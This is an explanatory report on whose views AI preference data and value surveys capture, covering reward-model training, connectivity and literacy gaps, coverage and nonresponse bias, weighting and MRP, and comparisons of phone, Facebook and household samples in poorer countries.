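# Measuring values across connectivity and literacy divides for globally representative AI feedback

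## How AI feedback and value surveys are collected, and whom they miss

Large language models write text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. Their first training, on web pages, books and code, teaches them to continue a text but doesn't give them a settled way of answering questions. Developers supply that in later training, partly with human feedback, also called preference data, which consists of people's judgements of model answers, usually a choice between two. Researchers who want to know whose outlook a finished model resembles often compare its answers with people's answers to a value survey, a questionnaire about what they consider right or important. Preference data comes from computer science and value surveys from sociology and political science, but both use a limited number of people's answers as evidence about many more people, sometimes all of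 humanity. How far that is justified depends on who is asked and how.

### From a choice between two answers to a trained model

Preference training depends on a small task repeated many thousands of times. Someone writes a prompt, such as a question from a woman whose husband objects to her widowed mother moving in. A model produces two or more answers. One might advise the couple to settle it between themselves, while another emphasizes a daughter's duty to her mother. An annotator, a person who labels data, usually for pay, reads the prompt and answers, consults the developer's guidelines on what counts as a good answer, and picks one. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that the technical literature calls these judgements "human preferences", though managers and clients with power over the annotators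 often decide which values take priority.

In the classic recipe the developer next fits a second model, the reward model, to the pile of choices. It gives every answer a score, r, and the fitting procedure adjusts the scores until they reproduce the choices as well as possible under this rule:

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

When two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50 per cent, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73 per cent. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with reward, to train the language model to produce answers that score high. Other methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers.

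Suppose 700 of 1,000 annotators prefer the first answer about the mother. A standard reward model scores that answer about 0.85 points higher than the other. The gap is the same whether the remaining 300 are scattered across countries or include every annotator from one country, and it doesn't reflect the preferences of people who were never asked.

### How a value survey is made

The World Values Survey, the best-known value survey, is run by a network of national research teams. It has run since 1981 in waves several years apart, and the seventh, from 2017 to 2022, covered more than 60 countries. The teams share a questionnaire of nearly 300 questions. Each team raises its own funding, translates the questionnaire, organises the interviews and sends its data to a shared archive, under common rules that set a minimum sample of 1,200 adults for most countries.

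A survey team draws its sample from a sampling frame, a list or procedure that determines who can be selected. Anyone outside the frame has no chance of selection. Where no usable register of residents exists, teams commonly pick census areas at random, then households within those areas, then one adult in each household. In a household survey, interviewers question these people in person. The interviewer reads a question aloud, such as how important religion is in the respondent's life, and hands over a card with the possible answers, from "very important" to "not at all important". The respondent names one, and the interviewer enters its number. Refusals and "don't know" have their own codes.

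Even this procedure misses people such as soldiers in barracks, hospital patients, homeless people, villagers in districts too dangerous to visit, and speakers of languages the questions weren't translated into. If they differ from everyone else in what the survey measures, the results have coverage bias. The World Bank's Global Findex surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of 141 economies in 2024, but in China, Russia and five other low- and middle-income economies, restrictions forced interviewers to work by phone. Phone interviews miss people without phones, so they are a poor way to measure phone ownership. The World Bank (2025) left China and Russia, among others, out of its regional averages.

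Nonresponse bias arises later, when some of the people selected do not answer and differ from those who do. A restaurant that puts a comment card on every table, for instance, hears mostly from delighted and furious customers. The usual remedy for both problems is weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches known population shares. For example, a teacher who wants the opinion of a class of ten girls and ten boys, but finds only two of the boys in the room, can count each boy five times. This restores the balance between girls and boys, but her result is only about as precise as one from seven pupils picked at random, so her effective sample size is about seven. The result may also still be biased if the two boys think differently from the eight who are absent.

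Comparing countries also requires measurement invariance, which means that the questions measure the same thing in the same way in each group. For example, a "yes" to "Is it hot today?" means a very different temperature in Oslo than in Khartoum.

*Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson et al., 2024) reviewed 44 papers that used public surveys about AI. Fourteen claimed representative samples, but they didn't use the word "representative" consistently. The median sample was 607 people, and six of the papers had an author from the Global South.

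### What each way of asking demands

How to recruit people for a survey and how to question them are separate decisions. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Can remote survey methods yield representative samples in LMICs?* (2024) covers four pandemic-era projects that combined the two differently. One called randomly generated phone numbers (random digit dialling) and interviewed whoever picked up. In another, Facebook users chose to take part and filled in an online form. Afrobarometer, an African network of opinion surveys, sampled households and interviewed people in person, while the World Bank phoned people it had first recruited face to face. Much AI feedback comes from another arrangement, the online panel, which is a pool of people who have signed up to do paid surveys or similar tasks online.

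A question's mode is how it is asked and answered, and modes differ a good deal in what they require of respondents.

| Mode | What the respondent needs | What the respondent can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Face to face | Time at home, often an hour or so, and a private corner | Phone, signal, electricity, reading |
| Phone interview | Signal, a charged phone within reach, a free stretch of time | Reading, a smartphone |
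| Recorded voice | The same, plus pressing keys or speaking to a machine | Reading, a smartphone |
| Text message | Signal, a charged phone, reading, typing | A smartphone, a fixed hour |
| Paper | Reading, writing, a way to return the form | Phone, signal, electricity |
| Online | A connected and charged device, reading, tapping or typing | An interviewer, usually a fixed hour |

A mode effect is a difference in answers caused only by the mode, when the same people are asked the same question. For example, diners who hear the specials tend to remember the last one, whereas diners who read a printed menu start at the top. Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. It leads a weary customer to confirm on the phone that the delivery was quick and, two questions later, that it was slow. Social desirability bias is the tendency to give the answer one expects others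 to approve of, as when patients tell the dentist they floss more often than they do.

An interviewer in the room or a relative sitting nearby, such as a mother-in-law, can make that last problem worse. An interviewer on the phone cannot see who else is listening. Nobody can overhear a text message, but it stays on the phone, and 40 per cent of phone owners in the low- and middle-income economies where the World Bank asked had no password on their phones.

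Preference comparisons are hard to collect through survey modes that don't require reading. Speaking two 300-word answers aloud takes about four minutes in total, and the listener has to remember the first while hearing the second. An annotator reading on a screen can look back and forth between them. This is one practical reason why the work ends up online, where annotators need internet access and the ability to read.

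### Coverage, subscriptions and use

Connectivity statistics measure several different things, and network coverage gives the most favorable picture. A person counts as covered if a signal reaches the place where they live, even if they own no device that can receive it. Subscription figures count accounts, so one person with three SIM cards is counted three times, and some subscriptions are for machines. Internet use figures count people, with users usually defined as those who went online within the past three months.

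Mobile subscription counts can far exceed the share of people who own a phone or use the internet. In 2025, Africa had 92 mobile subscriptions per 100 inhabitants, 56 of them with broadband, according to *Measuring digital development* (2025) by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies. Yet only 66 per cent of Africans owned a mobile phone and 36 per cent were online, according to ITU's *Over four in five people worldwide own a mobile phone* (2025). Planning an online survey from the total subscription figure would overestimate its reach more than twofold.

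According to the newest estimates, released in November, 6.3 billion people are online and 2 billion are offline (ITU, 2026). Networks of 3G or better cover 97 per cent of the world's population, so most people who are offline live within range of a signal.

| | World | High-income countries | Low-income countries | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the internet, 2026 (ITU) | 76% | 93% | 32% | 79% | 74% |
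| Own a mobile phone, aged 10 and over, 2026 (ITU); by sex, 2025 (ITU) | 84% | over 95% | 57% | 87% | 78% |

Year-on-year comparisons need care because ITU re-estimates earlier years as new data arrive. The estimate of internet use in low-income countries rose from 23 per cent in the 2025 edition to 32 per cent in the later one, but this is not one year's growth. The global urban figure fell from 85 to 82 per cent between the two editions, although overall use rose.

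The gender gap looks small in world averages because rich countries have nearly closed it. In low- and middle-income countries, women are 12 per cent less likely than men to use mobile internet, according to *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2026* (2026) from GSMA, the association of mobile network operators. TelecomLead's *GSMA Report* gives the shares as 74 per cent of men and 65 per cent of women. About 810 million women in these countries remain unconnected, more than two thirds of them in South Asia and Sub-Saharan Africa.

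The World Bank found no statistically significant gap in phone ownership between men and women in 96 economies, but a 65-percentage-point gap in Pakistan. More than 300 million women across Pakistan, India, Bangladesh, Egypt and Ethiopia don't have a phone.

### Reported and tested literacy

Haber's *UNESCO 60. yılda açıkladı* (2026) reports UNESCO's count of 739 million young people and adults who cannot read or write. Roughly 466 million of them, or 63 per cent, are women. The literacy rate is 88 per cent, up from 65 per cent in 1975.

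Much of the data behind such totals is reported literacy: a census taker asks someone, often the head of the household, whether each member can read and write a simple statement. Tested literacy requires people to show that they can read. The Demographic and Health Surveys, a long-running programme of household surveys in poorer countries, handed people without secondary schooling a card with a short sentence and asked them to read it out. Reported figures tend to be higher, because pride and guesswork both inflate them. Tests of comprehension are harder still to pass. The World Bank, UNESCO and UNICEF estimate that about 70 per cent of ten-year-olds in low- and middle-income countries cannot read and understand a simple text, a figure that appears in World Literacy Foundation's *International Literacy Day* (2026). Many of these children will improve, so the figure does not apply to adults.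 But a person can pass both the census question and the card test and still be unable to compare two pages of advice.

### The steps between a person and a feedback task

A household survey can reach someone who has no phone and cannot read. An online feedback task requires participants to meet a series of conditions, and nearly every one excludes some people.

People first need a signal good enough for the task. In low-income countries, 4G networks covered 56 per cent of the population and 38 per cent of rural people in 2025, according to ITU. People also need to keep their phone charged. Where electricity is intermittent, this favours basic phones, whose batteries last longer but which cannot display a feedback task.

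The next barrier is access to a phone. According to the World Bank, 68 per cent of adults in South Asia own a phone and about 16 per cent more use someone else's; in Sub-Saharan Africa, 75 per cent own one and about 8 per cent borrow. More than 80 per cent of adults in both regions therefore have access to a phone. A borrowed phone may be enough for a short call, but its owner has a say in when the call happens and who overhears it. In South Asia, 46 per cent of women have no phone of their own, compared with 19 per cent of men, and in Pakistan 40 per cent of women without one give family disapproval as a reason. Across low- and middle-income economies, 75 per cent of adults with primary education or less own a phone, compared with 93 per cent of those with at least secondary education.

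Across low- and middle-income countries, 84 per cent of adults have a phone but only 64 per cent have a smartphone, according to the World Bank's *The Global Findex Database 2025* (2025). The World Bank's *Mobile phone ownership is widespread. Why is digital inclusion still lagging?* puts smartphone ownership at 40 per cent in South Asia and 33 per cent in Sub-Saharan Africa. Combined with the phone ownership figures, these shares imply that 32 in 100 adults in South Asia have no phone and another 28 have a phone but not a smartphone, compared with 25 and 42 in Sub-Saharan Africa. Moving from online forms to ordinary voice calls would therefore extend a project's reach more in Sub-Saharan Africa. In South Asia, the project would still miss nearly half the women unless it could reach them on a relative's phone.

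Internet use comes next, at 67 per cent of adults in low- and middle-income economies. This is slightly above smartphone ownership because some people go online with other devices or borrow someone else's. Difficulty with reading is a hurdle in itself and also helps cause the earlier ones. The World Bank found that, among adults without a phone, 58 per cent in South Asia and 34 per cent in Sub-Saharan Africa gave difficulty with reading or typing as one of their reasons. When asked for their main reason, people most often named cost. Participants must also be able to read a language in which the task is offered, so a project that runs only in English misses someone who reads only Amharic.

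The largest drop probably comes at panel membership. Only 6 per cent of adults in low- and middle-income economies earn money online in any form, and paid annotators are at most a part of that group. Many of the rest could presumably join but have never heard of such work or don't want to do it. Others face a formal barrier, because digital work platforms in many countries require a SIM card in the worker's own name, according to the World Bank. In low- and middle-income economies, 23 per cent of phone owners use a SIM card registered to somebody else.

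People who do get in must still pass quality checks. Platforms and developers commonly test language skills, include questions with known answers, discard work submitted suspiciously fast or slowly, and block accounts that look like duplicates. These checks exist because paid online work attracts cheats and automated answers, but they can also remove honest people from groups that are already underrepresented at this stage, such as slow readers, people whose connection drops halfway through, and relatives who share a phone and so look like one person with two accounts.

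## What missing people do to an average, and when weighting repairs it

### Choosing the target population

A sample can have too many men or too few villagers only relative to the population it should represent. AI feedback has three plausible target populations: the people who use a model now, all adults, and everyone AI affects.

Current users have the clearest claim to be represented, since they read the answers and act on them. They are also easy to sample because the developer has their accounts. But sampling only them is circular, because people who can't afford mobile data or who struggle with long texts aren't users, and tuning the model to existing users' tastes gives those people little reason to start using it.

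Value surveys usually aim to represent all adults, whom census tables describe in some detail. *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a score for how closely a sample's make-up matches the world's. It starts from a similar position, that every person counts equally, whatever their nationality or influence. The weakness of targeting all adults is that many have never used a chatbot, so their choice between two chatbot answers may be little more than a quick guess.

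The case for including everyone affected by AI is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. For example, a bank may refuse a woman a loan because its staff followed a model's advice, even if she has never typed a prompt. The affected population also includes children. No register lists its members, and there is no agreed way to weight a person whom AI barely affects against one who lost her job to it. Hadfield's method allows unequal weights, based for instance on a country's AI capability or regulatory influence, but someone still has to decide who deserves more weight.

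"Representative" has no meaning until someone chooses which population the sample should represent. If three in five users of a chatbot are men, a sample of 600 men and 400 women matches the users but has too many men to represent all adults. Teams can also make this choice by accident. *Health Surveys Using Mobile Phones in Developing Countries* (Labrique, 2017) describes phone surveys whose starting frame is all mobile phone owners. An accurate survey of Ethiopian phone owners becomes biased if its author presents it as a survey of all Ethiopians.

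### The coverage formula

Suppose the target is all the adults of one country. A survey can reach a share c of them. The true average mixes the people it covers and the people it misses in proportion to their numbers:

true average = c × (mean of those covered) + (1 − c) × (mean of those missed)

However many people the survey interviews, it estimates only the mean of those covered. Subtracting the true average from that mean leaves the coverage bias:

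bias = (1 − c) × (mean of those covered − mean of those missed)

In a hypothetical country, 40 per cent of adults are online. Of these, 70 per cent agree with a statement, compared with 50 per cent of offline adults. The share of all adults who agree is therefore 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 50, or 58 per cent. An online survey finds 70 per cent, so its bias is 12 points, which is the offline share of the population (60 per cent) multiplied by the 20-point gap between the two groups. If the survey were meant to measure only people who are online, 70 per cent would be correct.

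Missing most of a population doesn't bias the average on questions where the missing people think like everyone else. Where they differ, the bias also depends on how many people are missing. At ITU's current figures for internet use, a 20-point gap between people online and offline would bias the average by about 1.4 points in high-income countries and 13.6 points in low-income ones. These figures are optimistic for AI feedback, because an online panel doesn't recruit everyone who is online. If one adult in twenty belongs to the panel, it misses 95 per cent of adults, even in a country where everyone is online.

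The survey contains no information about the people it misses, so the true level of agreement could be anywhere between 28 per cent, if nobody offline agrees, and 88 per cent, if everyone offline does. Suppose the statement is "the first answer is better", for the question about the widowed mother who wants to move in. A reward model trained on the online annotators' preferences scores the first answer 0.85 points higher than the second, whereas one trained on the preferences of all adults would score it 0.32 points higher. If fewer than about 37 per cent of offline adults preferred the first answer, most adults would favour the second, and the developer would be training the model to favour the less popular answer.

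### Why more answers don't help

Statisticians often judge an estimate by its mean squared error, which is the square of the bias plus the variance, where the variance measures error from random sampling. In the example, 10,000 online answers have a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 / 10,000, or 0.000021. The squared bias is 0.12², or 0.0144, nearly 700 times as large. A simple random sample of n adults has no bias and a variance of 0.58 × 0.42 / n, so its mean squared error is lower than the online survey's once n reaches 17.

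So 10,000 online answers are about as accurate as 17 answers from adults picked at random. A hundred online answers are about as accurate as 15 random ones, and a million are still only as accurate as 17, because collecting more reduces the variance but not the bias. The larger sample does make the estimate look more certain. With 10,000 answers, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 69.1 to 70.9 per cent, far from 58.

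*Making Online Polls More Accurate* (Arletti, Tanturri and Paccagnella, 2025) cites a comparison in which an online interview cost $10 and a face-to-face one $192. At those prices, $100,000 buys 10,000 online interviews or 520 face-to-face ones. In this example, the 520 would be about thirty times as informative as the 10,000, provided the people selected agree to talk.

That proviso matters, since people also go missing by refusing. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an identity that covers every reason for absence at once. Give each person in the population a 1 if the data include their answer and a 0 if not. The sample average minus the population average is then exactly the covariance between this indicator and people's opinions, divided by f, the fraction of the population that answered. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard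 deviations, and the standard deviation of the indicator is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f gives

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

where ρ is the correlation between answering and opinion and σ is the standard deviation of opinion in the population. This is only algebra, so it holds for any sample, however the researchers obtained it, as long as people's recorded answers are true.

If the invented country has 100 million adults, 10,000 answers make f equal to 0.0001 and the middle term about 100. With σ at 0.49, a correlation of 0.0024 is enough to produce the 12-point error. Most researchers would treat a correlation that small as zero. When everyone selected answers, random sampling typically keeps ρ near 1/√N, where N is the size of the population. Here that is 0.0001, but nothing ensures that ρ is this small when people volunteer. Meng calculates that if half of a population answers and ρ is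 0.05, the resulting average is no more accurate than one from 400 random answers. Half of the American electorate in 2016 was about 115 million people.

Researchers can't work out ρ from the sample alone, because everybody in it has a 1. They also need the true population figure from another source. Covid-19 vaccination was an unusually good test case because governments counted the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley et al., 2021) compared two very large American surveys with the official figures. One surveyed about 250,000 people a week through Facebook, and the other, the Census Bureau's Household Pulse, surveyed about 75,000. By May 2021 they overestimated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 and 14 percentage points, respectively. A conventional Axios-Ipsos poll of about 1,000 people was far more accurate.

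Yang, Dempsey and colleagues repeated the test in India, where 40 per cent of adults were active on Facebook, in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2024). The Facebook survey collected about 25,000 answers a week there but was wrong by 37 points on average, so a typical week's data was only as accurate as a random sample of two people. A probability-based phone survey of 2,700 people was wrong by 14 points and as accurate as a random sample of nine, so random selection did not fix nonresponse. The median ρ was smaller in India (0.0040) than in the United States (0.0079), according to their 2023 preprint, but the Indian error was larger because the respondents were a much smaller fraction of the population.

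The identity also implies that, for a given ρ and a similar sampling fraction, estimates from larger samples are off by more standard errors. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found this pattern in a poll taken before the 2024 US presidential election. Estimates of Donald Trump's vote were within the usual margin of error in states with small samples, such as Vermont and Wyoming, but were off by more than ten standard errors in California and Texas.

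*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues, objects that ρ reflects only errors of selection and is a poor guide to whether a survey can track trends. The objection about trends has good support. A survey that is 12 points too high every week still measures weekly changes correctly. In the preprint, the American Facebook data were as informative as about 15 randomly sampled answers for estimating the level of vaccination, but about 10,000 for estimating weekly changes. An online panel might likewise show whether people like a new model better than last year's, but only if the panel keeps attracting the same sort of people and those outside it change their minds at the same pace as those in it.

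### What weighting assumes

Weighting can remove a coverage bias completely. In the column headed "Case A", schooling explains the whole difference between online and offline adults in the invented country.

| | Share of online adults | Online adults who agree | Share of offline adults | Offline adults who agree, Case A | Offline adults who agree, Case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary schooling | 75% | 80% | 25% | 80% | 80% |
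| Less schooling | 25% | 40% | 75% | 40% | 20% |

A census would show that 45 per cent of adults have secondary schooling. The analyst weights the online respondents to match this share and gets 0.45 × 80 + 0.55 × 40 = 58 per cent, which is the true figure. In Case B, less-schooled adults who are offline agree only half as often as less-schooled adults who are online. The true figure is now 49 per cent, but the analyst still gets 58 because the online answers and the census haven't changed.

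Weighting therefore depends on the assumption that, within each group, people who answer think like those who don't. *Selection Bias in Nonprobability Surveys*, a dissertation that borrows its terms from causal inference, calls this exchangeability. *Post-stratified importance sampling* (2026) points out that nobody can test this assumption with the sample alone. The assumption can also hold for only some of a survey's questions. In poorer countries, phone owners have fewer children than other people, and fewer of their children die. *Measuring under-5 mortality and fertility through mobile phone surveys* found that, across 34 countries, adjusting for schooling, wealth and similar traits removed the difference in child deaths but, in many countries, left a difference in births.

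The other assumption, positivity, is that every group that matters has some chance of appearing in the sample. Weighting can't represent a group with no respondents, because there are no answers to weight. An analyst can merge the empty group with a neighbouring one, which assumes that the two think alike, or drop it from the target population and say so. If living without an internet connection itself shapes what people think, then offline adults are an empty group in every online survey. Weighting by age and sex uses the answers of online women of fifty, for example, to represent offline women of the same age.

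The choice of weighting variables matters more than the decision to weight. The weights for the Indian Facebook survey adjusted for age and gender but not for schooling or rural residence. After weighting, 74 per cent of respondents had been to college, compared with 13 per cent of Indian adults.

### The price in precision

Even when both assumptions hold, weighting makes an estimate less precise. Let q be a group's share of the population and p its share of a sample of n people. Each member of the group gets the weight q/p. The weighted estimate is the sum of the group averages, each multiplied by q, and each average comes from only n × p answers. If opinions have the same variance σ² within every group, the variance of the estimate is (σ²/n) × Σq²/p, where Σ means the sum over groups. The factor Σq²/p is the design effect, and dividing n by it gives the effective sample size.

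If a group makes up 60 per cent of the population but 5 per cent of a sample of 1,000, weighting the sample to match the population gives a design effect of 0.6²/0.05 + 0.4²/0.95, or about 7.4. The weighted sample is then about as precise as a simple random sample of 136 people. Each of the group's 50 respondents has a weight of 12, so if two of them misread the question, the national figure shifts by more than two points.

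Oversampling a small group reduces precision much less. If the proportions were reversed, with 5 per cent of the population supplying 60 per cent of the sample, the design effect would be 2.3 and the thousand answers would count as about 442. Hadfield stresses this asymmetry, noting that surplus answers waste money, while weighting up scarce answers multiplies their noise as well.

Labrique reports that weighting World Bank phone surveys produced design effects of 1.8 in Zimbabwe, 5.2 in Mozambique, 6.3 in Afghanistan and 11.6 in Ethiopia. With a design effect of 11.6, 1,000 interviews give about as much precision as 86 from a simple random sample. Capping the largest weights would recover some precision but let some of the bias back in. Labrique prefers to prevent the problem during fieldwork. The automated system asks for age, sex and schooling first, and ends the call if the respondent's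 group has already filled its quota. This means dialling more numbers, but automated dialling costs little.

This effective sample size is easy to confuse with the 17 answers in the earlier example. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains that the usual measure, which goes back to the statistician Leslie Kish, reflects only how unequal the weights are, while Meng's includes the bias. An effective sample size of 136 on Kish's measure therefore doesn't show whether the fifty people resemble those they stand for.

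### Multilevel regression with poststratification

Adjusting for sex, age, schooling, region and religion together creates thousands of combinations, or cells, most with few respondents or none. Raking avoids this by adjusting the weights to match one variable at a time, repeating the cycle until the weighted sample has the right totals for each. It needs only the separate totals for each variable, but as Arletti and colleagues note, it may get the combinations wrong. For example, the weighted sample could have the correct numbers of women and villagers but too few village women.

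Multilevel regression with poststratification instead estimates the average answer in every cell. The analyst first fits a model that predicts people's answers from their characteristics. The model is "multilevel" because it pulls the estimate for a category, such as a region, towards the average of all the categories, and pulls harder when that category has few respondents. So the estimate for a cell with three respondents depends mostly on the answers of similar people in other cells. In poststratification, the analyst then multiplies each cell's predicted average by the cell's population, adds up the results and divides by the total population.

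The method's best-known success used a very unrepresentative sample. For *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, Wang, Rothschild and colleagues polled 345,858 Xbox users before the 2012 US presidential election. Of these users, 93 per cent were men and 65 per cent were under 30, and their raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney. The team divided the electorate into 176,256 cells by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. The day before the election, their adjusted estimate of Barack Obama's share was within 0.6 percentage points of the result.

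Not every sample can be corrected this way. Women made up only 7 per cent of the Xbox sample, but that was still about 24,000 people. The respondents had stated their party and their previous vote, which predict an American's next vote very well, and an exit poll of 101,638 voters supplied the size of each cell. Answers to a question about duty to parents have no predictor as strong as a past vote. If an online panel includes no village women without schooling, the model will still estimate their answers by extrapolating from village women who went to school and townswomen who didn't, and the census step will then weight that guess by the millions of women in the missing group.

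Census data may also be inadequate. The method needs the number of people in every cell, but statistical offices usually publish tables of only a few variables at a time, partly to protect privacy, as Marbach (2026) observes in *Bounding MrP*. Analysts commonly fill the gap by assuming that the variables are independent or by taking the relation between them from a national survey. Marbach instead computes the lowest and highest estimates consistent with the published tables.

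Suppose we know that half the adults in a district are women and 40 per cent of adults have no schooling, but not how many of the unschooled are women. Predicted agreement is 20 per cent for unschooled women, 50 per cent for unschooled men and 60 per cent for everyone else. The bounds on agreement across the district are then 44 per cent, if all the unschooled adults are women, and 56 per cent, if all are men. Assuming that sex and schooling are independent gives 50 per cent and hides this range. In the Swiss referendums that Marbach reanalyses, the bounds were narrow enough to be useful, but Switzerland has good census tables.

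### Correcting a large online sample with a small household one

When a census lacks the right variables, such as whether people share phones, how many hours they spend online or whether they read easily, a household survey can supply them. In propensity weighting, the analyst combines the household and online samples, models how likely a person with given characteristics is to appear in the online one, and weights each online respondent by the inverse of that probability. The household survey doesn't need to include the opinion question, which keeps it short. But the method assumes exchangeability and positivity, just as ordinary weighting does. More elaborate versions, such as the one in *Doubly robust integration of nonprobability and probability survey data* (2025), add a model of the opinions and are designed to stay accurate in large samples if either model is right.

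Asking the opinion question in both surveys costs more but removes much of the guesswork. In the invented country, suppose a household survey interviews 1,000 adults at random, 600 of them offline. Adding their answers to the 10,000 from the internet gives 68.9 per cent agreement, barely better than the online survey alone. Meng advises giving small, high-quality sources far more weight than their size suggests. Here the analyst can take the online adults' average from the online survey and the offline adults' average from the household interviews, then weight them 40 per cent and 60 per cent. The result centres on 58 per cent and is as precise as a random sample of about 1,590. The online answers, which on their own were only as accurate as a random sample of 17, therefore add the equivalent of nearly 600 interviews.

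That gain disappears if online volunteers differ from other people who are online. The household survey includes 400 connected adults for comparison, but with a sample that small, the analyst could reliably detect only a difference well above five points. Even then, the cause might be unclear, because one group answered an interviewer and the other answered on a screen. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) notes that methods for combining samples generally assume accurate answers, and that paid online surveys often don't provide them.

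Researchers can sometimes correct a survey using a related quantity whose true value they know. Yang and colleagues did this in a preprint for reluctance to be vaccinated, which tracks actual vaccination closely. Adding official vaccination figures raised the Facebook survey's effective sample size from 13 to 7,896, though the benchmark was itself an estimate modelled from the Axios–Ipsos poll. Governments keep no comparable figures on values, such as what people think children owe their parents.

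With preference data, the household interviewer would also have to read both model answers aloud to anyone who cannot read them.

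## Comparisons of household, phone and online samples in poorer countries

### Four recruitment methods against official household surveys

During the Covid-19 pandemic, several organisations surveyed the same poorer countries at about the same time but recruited respondents differently, which allowed an unplanned comparison of recruitment methods. Collins, Contreras and colleagues (2024), in *Can Remote Survey Methods Yield Nationally Representative Samples in LMICs?*, compared 31 of the resulting samples with official household surveys. The samples came from Burkina Faso, Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Sierra Leone, Colombia, the Philippines and Mexico City.

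These samples came from the four pandemic-era projects mentioned earlier. Innovations for Poverty Action dialled numbers at random and completed about 800 to 2,000 interviews per country, while Afrobarometer interviewed 1,200 to 2,400 people face to face. The World Bank mostly called numbers that households had given in earlier surveys. Facebook collected far more responses than the other three, from 15,328 in Burkina Faso to 968,431 in Colombia.

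For each sample, Collins and colleagues took the share of respondents with a given trait and subtracted the share in the country's most recent large household survey. They then averaged these gaps across countries, counting each sample equally regardless of size. The table shows the average gaps in percentage points, before and after each project applied its own weights.

| | Benchmark | Random dialling | Call list | Facebook | Face to face |
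|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 53% | −5 → +3 | 0 → 0 | −16 → −6 | −3 → −4 |
| Lives in a major city | 36% | +9 → −3 | −5 → 0 | +29 → +31 | −2 → −2 |
| Primary school not completed | 27% | −20 → −7 | +2 → −1 | −25 → −25 | −10 → −10 |
| Primary school | 33% | −9 → +7 | −9 → −10 | −30 → −30 | −3 → −3 |
| Secondary school | 23% | +16 → +1 | +1 → +6 | +5 → +7 | +12 → +13 |
| Advanced education | 17% | +12 → 0 | +6 → +6 | +50 → +47 | −3 → −3 |

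The Facebook samples missed nearly everyone without secondary schooling. In Burkina Faso, 70 per cent of adults had not completed primary school, compared with only 1 per cent of the Facebook respondents. Advanced education was reported for 3 per cent of adults and 68 per cent of respondents. As in India, Facebook's weights did not adjust for schooling, so weighting barely changed these figures.

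Adding schooling to the weights would have nominally closed the gap, but roughly 150 people would then have represented 70 per cent of adults in Burkina Faso. Each would have counted about seventy times, and the effective sample size would have dropped from 15,328 to about 310. Those 150 people could also fill in an online form despite not having finished primary school, so it is doubtful that they represent adults with similar schooling who couldn't.

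Weighting worked much better for random dialling, but it left imbalances within the weighting groups. Innovations for Poverty Action weighted its samples to match the share of adults who had completed secondary school, and the two upper levels of education came out almost exactly right. Among adults with less education, the samples had too many who had finished primary school (+7 in the table) and too few who hadn't (−7). Similarly, the age bands used for weighting ended at 30 and 60, and the weighted samples were still 7 points short of people over 55.

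Employment before the pandemic is a stricter test of how well a sample matches the benchmark than the traits used for weighting, because the weights didn't adjust for it. The random-dialling samples overstated employment by 8 percentage points before weighting and 7 after. They also overstated average household size by 0.8 people before weighting and 1.3 after.

The results behind these averages differ widely between countries. In random-dialling samples, the share of women was 24 percentage points too low in Burkina Faso and 10 points too high in Colombia. Some averages are also based on very few countries. The call-list figures for education come from Kenya alone, and the Facebook figures for city dwellers come from Burkina Faso and Kenya.

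The benchmarks were two to five years old when the pandemic surveys began. Schooling and urbanisation had increased since then, so part of each gap may reflect real change. Such change could explain much of the 6-point surplus of highly educated people in Kenya's call list, since the Kenyan benchmark dates from 2015–16, but it can't explain a 50-point surplus. Differences in question wording also matter, particularly for employment, where some surveys asked about the past week and others about the past four weeks. The Kenyan random-dialling survey interviewed only users of digital financial services, who were more than 85 per cent of adults. Collins and colleagues kept each project's own weights, and better weights might have narrowed the gaps more.

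Many more people have gone online since 2020 and 2021, so a Facebook survey today would probably reach a wider range of people. But annotation platforms recruit more narrowly than Facebook, which invited ordinary users as they looked at their feeds. Annotation workers could therefore easily differ more from the general population than the Facebook samples did.

The face-to-face samples were also flawed. In Nigeria, 15 per cent of Afrobarometer's respondents had not completed primary school, compared with 48 per cent in the benchmark, and Afrobarometer's weights did not adjust for schooling.

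### Who in the household answers the phone

The call lists' perfect score on women may be misleading, because Collins and colleagues seem to have counted all the adults in each household, including those who never came to the phone. Their Nigerian call list contains 6,205 people, of whom 52 per cent are women and 32 per cent are heads of household. But the World Bank interviewed only 1,950 Nigerian households in that round, and these contained 6,178 adults, according to *Representativeness of individual-level data in COVID-19 phone surveys* (Brubaker, Kilic and Wollburg, 2021). Among the people who answered the questions, 27 per cent were women and 83 per cent were heads of household.

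Which member of a household answers hardly matters for a question about the roof or the water supply, since one person can answer for all. It matters more for questions of opinion. Asked whether a widowed mother should move in with her married daughter, the head of the household can give only his own view, and his wife may disagree.

The World Bank ran similar surveys in Ethiopia, Malawi and Uganda. Ambel, McGee and Tsegay (2021), in *Reducing Bias in Phone Survey Samples*, examined these and the Nigerian survey at the household level. In Malawi, 73 per cent of households had given a phone number, and 74 per cent of those took part. Households with a number were better off, with 11 per cent coming from the poorest fifth of all Malawian households and 28 per cent from the richest fifth. In Nigeria, where 99 per cent had given a number, limiting the sample to these households introduced almost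 no bias.

Some of the phone numbers on the call lists belonged to a household's neighbours or friends. The World Bank tried to reach 771 households in rural Ethiopia through such numbers. Collins and colleagues suggest that call lists and random dialling differ mainly in nonresponse, because both use live interviewers and depend on mobile phones. However, call lists also have wider coverage because they include neighbours' and friends' numbers.

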